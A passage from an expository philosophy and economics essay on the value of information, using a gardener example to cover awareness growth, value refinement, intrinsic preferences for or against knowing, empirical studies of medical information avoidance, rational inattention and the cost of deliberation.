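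Schwarz admits that this is not conclusive. The gardener might match his beliefs to his evidence every time without knowing what he believes. Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent can act rationally on a belief it does not know it has. Their example is a dog that comes to a fork with three paths, rules out two by smell, and follows its quarry down the third. But the dog can smell a difference between the paths, whereas the gardener's beliefs would have to respond to a difference that does not affect what he sees. Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock is a better case for externalism, because the hand looks slightly different in each position.

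If Schwarz is right, Value of Evidence holds for agents who are certain of their own rationality, and other agents only need to be cautious. If some agents can respond perfectly to evidence they cannot identify, either the principle or the updating rule has to change. Ye's replacement principle applies in both cases, because it requires only that the agent will carry out the plan that was best beforehand. For example, a gardener who is sure to water the garden no matter what he sees can safely look out of the window, even if he has no idea what he will believe afterwards.

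### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

So far the gardener has known every possibility in advance. But suppose he has never heard of leatherjackets, grubs that eat grass roots and can turn even a wet lawn brown. When a neighbour tells him about them, he cannot conditionalize, because he has no earlier probability for a possibility he had never considered. Philosophers call this kind of change *awareness growth*.

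*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes two proposals for how agents should handle becoming aware of new possibilities. Richard Bradley holds that the agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If a gardener thought rain and dry weather equally likely, and now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of grubs, he should give 40 per cent each to rain without grubs and dry weather without grubs. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson add a rule for agents who expect their awareness to grow but do not know how. Their present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have afterwards, and they should not expect their preferences to change.

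This is a gap in the theory that more careful reasoning would not fill. The formula for the value of information sums over the possible results of an observation, and the gardener cannot list results he has never thought of. He needs another way to estimate the value of asking his neighbour what else can go wrong with a lawn.

### Finding out what one values

London and Mohseni make a similar estimate for reflection on one's own values. In their model, an agent refines an act by distinguishing different ways of doing it. Suppose the gardener has always treated watering as a single act worth 6, but he could use a can or a sprinkler. He is equally likely to use either, and has never asked himself which he prefers. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he would value both methods at 6, and a 50 per cent chance that he would value one at 8 and the other at 4. If he reflects first, he can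 use the better method, so he expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. The reflection is worth 1 to him, as much as the 80 per cent forecast.

They prove that refining one's best act always has positive expected value under two assumptions:

- *Refinement reflection*: the act's present utility equals the average utility the agent expects it to have after reflection, weighting each way of doing it by its probability.
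- *Refinement uncertainty*: there is some chance that the different ways of doing it will turn out to have different utilities.

The proof resembles Good's. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above it if the numbers differ and both have some weight. Before reflecting, the gardener can expect the average of the two methods, and afterwards he can choose the better one.

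Reflection in this model always raises expected utility, whereas Good's theorem shows only that information never lowers it. The result is stronger because the agent gains new options as well as new knowledge. If the gardener had known all along that he valued the can at 8 and the sprinkler at 4, but had picked one without thinking, he could have gained 2 by noticing that he had a choice. If he had instead found out that he cared whether his neighbour came out to talk while he watered, he still could not have chosen whether that happened, and the discovery would have been worth nothing unless it changed whether he watered. London and Mohseni's theorem therefore combines the value of information with a kind of value of control.

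Reflection also takes time. If each round takes time of equal value and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least the value of that time.

London and Mohseni also argue that refinement can resolve some dilemmas without measuring competing values on a common scale. Sartre's young man might realize that he could carry messages for the Resistance in his own town while living with his mother. If this served both aims at least as well as his other options did, and served one aim better, he would not need to decide how much each aim mattered. The theorem shows only that there is some chance of finding such an option, provided the agent's uncertainty does not rule one out.

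London and Mohseni's example of a conflict between people is an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. The arborist turns out to want the seeds and the baker the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni prove that both sides in a symmetric bargaining problem can expect to gain from refinement if they might care about different parts of what they are dividing. Their result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss is more limited. It shows that the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium can be expected to rise, but not that the player who refines will benefit. It also does not apply to games like chess, where the rules guarantee that the players' interests remain opposed.

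### Discovering that one was not indifferent

The arborist wants the seeds for growing more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. Both may only be discovering what they need for aims they already had. The distinction between valuing a thing and being indifferent to it faces a harder case when an agent finds that something it considered only a means, or unimportant, matters to it in itself.

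The gardener has assumed that he is indifferent to rain in itself, but he may never have considered the sound of rain on the shed roof. Suppose he realizes that he has always loved that sound and that it is worth 2 to him. Then he was wrong about his own values, because "green grass, no bother" was not a complete description of an outcome. The distinction still holds, since he can ask whether changing the rain would matter to him with everything else he values held fixed. But his answer depends on which details he has thought of, so he should not be certain of it.

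This discovery would not help him decide whether to water the lawn. Watering does not affect the rain, so the sound adds 1 to the expected utility of each act. But the discovery would raise the value of controlling the rain from 4 to 5.

If he had only come to love the sound that night, his earlier view of his values would have been correct, and the values themselves would have changed. London and Mohseni set such changes aside, including those caused by "transformative" experiences that alter what a person prefers. Their model covers only people who are working out more precisely what they are already committed to.

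Changes in value can make free information harmful in the same way as mistakes in updating. Suppose the forecast is printed next to an article that might persuade the gardener to count the bother of watering as 12 instead of 4. He would then never water, which is worth 5 by his present values. If the article would persuade him with probability v, reading the page is worth 7 − 2v, so he should avoid it if v is more than one half.

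That calculation assumes the article would corrupt his values, but the article might instead make him realize how much he has always hated watering. In that case his present figure of −4 is wrong, and he would be right to stop. Refinement reflection offers some help. If he expects the article to lower his opinion of watering on balance, he must either lower it now or deny that the article would clarify values he already has, but refinement reflection does not settle which he should do. He cannot decide by predicting his behaviour, because he would behave the same way after reading the article whether it clarified his values or changed them. He needs an account of what makes a later preference a discovery about his values instead of a change in them, and London and Mohseni's theorem takes that distinction for granted.

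## When knowing is wanted or feared for itself, or costs something

So far the gardener has cared about the forecast only because it might change what he does about the lawn. But many people like or dislike knowing things whether or not they can act on them. Finding out also usually takes time, money or effort.

### Not wanting to know the ending

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example from Bradley and Steele. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you can first read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to you if you read it in suspense but only 3 if you know the ending, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, you will read the novel and get 10. With it, you will switch to the biography and get 6, so this free information makes you 4 worse off.

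Your enjoyment of the novel does not depend on who the villain is. The novel is worth 10 if the butler did it and you don't know, so in Good's proof its value is still 10 after you learn that he did it. But from the summary you learn both that the butler did it and that you now know he did, and the second spoils the book.

Describing each possible result as "the butler did it and I know it", and so on for the other suspects, doesn't save the proof. The proof requires exactly one result to be true whether or not you look, and if you leave the summary unread, none of these is true. A reader's comment on Schwarz's post suggests instead that discovering the villain in the last chapter and reading a novel whose ending you know are different acts. If so, reading the summary removes the first option, and the proof also assumes that looking removes no options.

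The gardener might feel the same way about the weather. The 80 per cent forecast is worth 1 to him through the choices it changes. If he dislikes knowing by d, reading it is worth 7 − d and not reading it is worth 6, so he should leave it unread if d is more than 1. If d is 1.5, he should still read a perfect forecast, which is worth 2. If he is curious instead and values knowing at 0.5, he should read even the 55 per cent forecast, which cannot change what he does.

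### Finding out sooner or later

A fixed dislike of knowing is a crude assumption, because the gardener will see tomorrow's weather in any case. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) develops a theory of agents who care about when they find out. Suppose the gardener has left the lawn alone and can no longer change his mind, so he will get 10 or 0 with equal probability. He can find out tonight which he will get, or wait until morning. If he cares only about the lawn and the bother, he should be indifferent between the two.

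In a simple version of Kreps and Porteus's theory, he applies a further function g to the expected utility he will have after tonight's news, and then averages:

Value = Σ P(tonight's news) × g(expected utility given that news)

If g(x) = x²/10, learning tonight is worth 5 and waiting is worth 2.5, so he wants to know now. If g(x) = √(10x), learning tonight is still worth 5 but waiting is worth about 7.07, so he would rather wait. An agent prefers early news if the graph of g curves upwards, prefers late news if it curves downwards, and is indifferent if it is a straight line.

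A preference for late news of this kind would not stop the gardener reading the 80 per cent forecast while he can still water. His expected utility is 6 without the forecast and would be 8 or 6 after it, so reading it cannot leave him worse off. The preference could stop someone whose expected utility would fall after bad news. Suppose a woman has an even chance of developing an incurable illness. She values a healthy future at 100 and a future with the illness at 36, and her g(x) is √x. Waiting is worth √68, or about 8.25, and a test now is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so she declines the test. If knowing early let her plan better and raised the value of a future with the illness to 40, she would still decline. If it raised that value to 49, the test would be worth 8.5 and she would take it.

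*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) adds to expected utility theory the feelings people have while they wait for an outcome, and shows that these can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose the gardener is 65 per cent confident of rain, so that leaving the lawn alone is worth 6.5 and watering 6. Suppose he also gets 1 from a calm night if he is sure the grass will be green. In the evening he prefers to plan on watering, which is then worth 7. By morning the night is over, so he prefers not to water. If he foresees this in the evening, he can't be sure the grass will be green, and he loses the calm night too.

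These theories also complicate the dispute about risk. Wakker argued that agents who violate independence will refuse some free information. Grant, Kajii and Polak (1996), in *Preference for Information*, asked whether agents who always welcome information must therefore obey independence, if they can like information even when they have no choice to make. The published version, *Intrinsic Preference for Information* (1998), gives an example of an agent who likes information but does not maximize expected utility. An agent's liking for information can outweigh the features of its attitude to risk that would otherwise lead it to refuse.

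### Why people might expect news to hurt

The chance of bad news does not by itself explain why people avoid news, because an agent that conditionalizes cannot expect its beliefs to become less favourable on average. Suppose the gardener's mood improves by 0.02 for every percentage point of confidence in rain. At 50 per cent his mood is worth 1. The 80 per cent forecast will change this to 1.6 or 0.4, with equal chances, so the average is still 1.

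A curved g avoids this problem but creates another. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, report an objection by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler. Many such models imply that someone who avoids information when expecting the worst must also avoid it when expecting something good, but people often avoid it only when expecting the worst.

Golman and colleagues appeal to attention. People think more about something they have just found out than about something they merely suspect, so news magnifies whatever feeling goes with the subject. An employee who expects a poor evaluation may leave it unread for this reason, although it would help her improve. If she can't stop wondering about it, curiosity pulls her the other way. Their measure of the desire for an answer extends the formula for the value of information:

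Desire for an answer = Σ P(answer) × U(beliefs and attention after that answer) − U(beliefs and attention now)

Here U is calculated for the best later action in each case. If beliefs and attention have no value of their own, this is the ordinary value of information.

Five online experiments with 2,361 people tested the theory by letting them find out the answer to a riddle or their score on a test. People wanted the answer more when it seemed more important and when the question had come up more recently, even though they could not use the answer. They wanted their scores more when they expected good news. Models based only on hope and dread cannot explain the interest in the riddle, because nobody had anything to hope for or dread.

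### Refusing useful news and paying for useless news

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited disorder of the nervous system. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show almost for certain whether they have. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of Predictive Testing*, counted 9,407 tests at 23 UK centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimate that 17.4 per cent of adults at 50 per cent risk took one. The UK has no complete register of such adults, so they estimated the number from the prevalence of the disease.

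Not all of the other 83 per cent refused to know. Some had never heard that a relative was ill, and others would have found it hard to get to a clinic. Some may have avoided the test for strategic reasons, because UK insurers can ask for the result when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease* (2024). The primer's main explanation is that no treatment can slow the disease. This fits the instrumental account, since the result would be more useful if such a treatment existed. But the result can also affect decisions about children, savings and work. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that untested people made these decisions as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

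Refusals are common for other diseases too. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six further datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 per cent avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The figure was 24 per cent for diabetes and 40 per cent for Huntington's. This difference does not show whether people avoid a result because it is frightening or because it is useless, since news of an incurable disease is often both.

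Experiments can test whether people want or fear knowing for itself. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) took blood from 194 young adults and offered to test it for two types of herpes. To avoid the test, 6.7 per cent gave up $10 for type 1 and 11.9 per cent for type 2, which most participants considered worse, even though a positive result could have helped them protect their partners. More people gave up $10 to have the tests, 22.7 per cent for type 1 and 25.3 per cent for type 2.

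The avoiders' motives were mixed. Of 25 who answered a later question, 15 said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Nine of the other ten said a positive result would cause them needless stress, but five also worried that other people would find out, which is a reason to avoid the test even for someone who doesn't mind knowing.

Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) also describes a lottery involving the same people. One envelope had a 10 per cent chance of containing $10, and another had a 10 per cent chance of containing $100. Participants could open them for free about half an hour later, and knowing earlier would not help them win. Yet 42.8 per cent gave up 50 cents to open the $100 envelope at once, and 17.5 per cent did so for the $10 envelope. Others gave up 50 cents to avoid opening an envelope early: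 24.7 per cent for the $100 envelope and 35.6 per cent for the $10 one. An agent indifferent to knowing would have kept the 50 cents in every case.

Some people will accept pain to get news they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants could learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately if they agreed to a painful stimulus. They agreed in nearly half of the high-pain trials, and more readily when the lottery's prizes were larger or further apart.

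People also care about the form news takes. Ben, the forecaster who never predicts rain before a dry day, gives *positively skewed* information to anyone hoping for rain, because only his good news is conclusive. Ada's is negatively skewed, because only her bad news is conclusive. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, found a strong preference for positively skewed information in laboratory experiments, and field studies gave similar results. According to the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?*, almost all the people who refused highly accurate sources also refused negatively skewed ones, but many accepted positively skewed ones. A doctor might therefore persuade some reluctant patients to take a test that can rule out a disease but cannot confirm it.

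### Is knowledge just another outcome?

Defenders of the instrumental account can accept all these findings. If a reader prefers to finish the novel in suspense, Joyce's test for a complete outcome requires her to include the suspense in the outcome. She then disvalues knowing the ending, so the summary is not free information in the sense Good's theorem requires. On this reply, the experiments refute only the assumption that people are generally indifferent to knowing.

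The reply is correct, but if we can add a taste for knowledge or ignorance whenever someone makes a surprising choice, no choice will ever count against the account. Wakker worried about the same kind of circularity. To avoid it, we have to estimate the taste from some choices and use it to predict others.

Suppose the gardener refuses the 80 per cent forecast but would read a perfect one. He may maximize expected utility and have a fixed dislike of knowing, worth between 1 and 2. Or he may not mind knowing, but give extra weight to bad outcomes, as he did when r(p) was p². We can tell which by offering him the 55 per cent forecast, which would not change what he does on either hypothesis. He will give something up to avoid seeing it if he dislikes knowing, but won't care whether he sees it if he is only cautious about risk.

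Useless information is a good test of whether people want knowledge for itself, because it can't improve their choices. But the experimenter must make sure it really is useless. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish a "pure psychic preference" for learning early about one's future consumption from the planning value of learning early about one's income. Learning something half an hour early in a laboratory is little help with planning, but someone who wants an early answer about a job may only want it to decide whether to look for a flat.

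Oster and colleagues' findings are harder to explain. A dislike of knowing can explain why a person at 50 per cent risk of Huntington's would decline the test, but not why she would then plan her life as if she were healthy, or why the untested people in the study were optimistic about their chances. Oster and colleagues explain both with a model in which people hold more optimistic beliefs than the evidence supports because those beliefs are pleasant. This changes how agents form beliefs as well as what they value. The model includes the standard one as a special case, so it was bound to fit the data at least as well. The better evidence for it is that it fits the data under assumptions about people's preferences that Oster and colleagues consider reasonable.

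### The price of paying attention

An agent who doesn't mind knowing may still reasonably refuse information that takes too much money, time or effort to get. If reading the 80 per cent forecast took time and effort worth more than 1 to the gardener, he should water without reading it. *Uncertainty and Denial* (2014) asked people whether they would pay between $0 and $2,000 to learn an hour early whether they would gain or lose $1,000. Fewer wanted to know as the price rose. When the information was free, their interest rose with the probability of the event, but when it had a price, they wanted it most at intermediate probabilities. The second pattern makes sense if people won't pay to confirm what they already expect, though the effect was small.

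Attention also has a cost. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, an agent chooses how closely to attend to something, at a cost that rises with the amount of uncertainty this removes, usually measured in Shannon's bits. Howard objected to using bits to measure what information is worth, but here they measure only the cost of taking it in.

Suppose each bit of information costs the gardener 2.5, and that reading more carefully makes him right more often, equally often on wet and dry days. His best level of care makes him right 80 per cent of the time. This takes about 0.28 bits, so it costs about 0.7, and it brings him a gain of 1. Being right every time would take a full bit, which would cost 2.5 for a gain of 2.

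If processing each bit of information lowers his payoff by 5, no reading of this kind is worth the effort. But he can also choose which mistakes to avoid. Suppose he glances out only for strong signs of rain, notices them on 32 per cent of wet days, and imagines them on 10 per cent of dry ones. He gains 0.34 by leaving the lawn alone when he thinks he sees them, and loses about 0.27 to the effort of looking. Rationally inattentive agents therefore gather less information and look for the facts most likely to change what they do.

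### Why a little information may not be worth buying

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has none. If each unit has the same positive price, a small enough amount is therefore never worth buying, even if a large amount is.

For example, the gardener gains nothing from forecast accuracy between 50 and 60 per cent, and 0.05 from each further percentage point. If he has to pay 0.03 for every point above 50, he loses 0.3 on a 60 per cent forecast and breaks even at 75 per cent. A perfect forecast costs 1.5 and is worth 2, so he should buy it. If the price rises above 0.04 a point, he should not buy a forecast of any accuracy.

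The result still holds if he has more than two acts. Even for an agent who can make small adjustments, like Ramsey's, the value of weak evidence typically grows with the square of its strength, so evidence a tenth as strong is worth about a hundredth as much. If each unit of strength has the same price, the first units still cost more than they are worth.

Radner and Stiglitz's conditions require a small amount of information to be weak evidence, but it can instead be a small chance of strong evidence. Suppose an envelope contains the truth about tomorrow's weather one day in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It is worth 0.02 to the gardener, a hundredth of the value of perfect information, and doubling the chance doubles the value. He should buy even the smallest such chance if the price is low enough. So occasional glances for unmistakable signs of rain can be worthwhile when a hasty reading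 of the forecast is not.

### Deciding how long to think

Working out whether the forecast is worth reading also takes effort. Suppose the gardener normally reads it, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a careful calculation would show he should stop, which would save him 0.5 today. The calculation is worth 0.05 to him on average, so he should skip it if the effort is a loss of 0.1. But reaching that conclusion also took a calculation, and he could ask whether that one was worth making. If every decision about how long to think required another decision of the same kind, he would never begin.

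More computing power would not remove the regress. Adding the cost of thinking to the utilities doesn't remove it either, because this gives the agent a harder problem, which also takes thought to solve. London and Mohseni's rule of reflecting until the expected gain falls below the value of the time has the same difficulty, since the agent must estimate the gain before it reflects.

At some point the agent has to stop calculating without having worked out that it should. Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. The gardener might have a habit of reading the forecast whenever it takes less than a minute. He can examine the habit occasionally instead of every day. If he loses 3 by doing a thorough review and expects it to improve his results by 0.05 a day on average, he can expect to recover the loss in 60 days.

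We can still use expected utility theory to judge the gardener's habit, even though he didn't use it to choose the habit. Someone who knew how often the forecast was right, and what his time was worth, could work out whether another habit would have served him better. But the theory cannot require him to make that comparison before everything he does, because making the comparison is itself an action and would require another comparison first.
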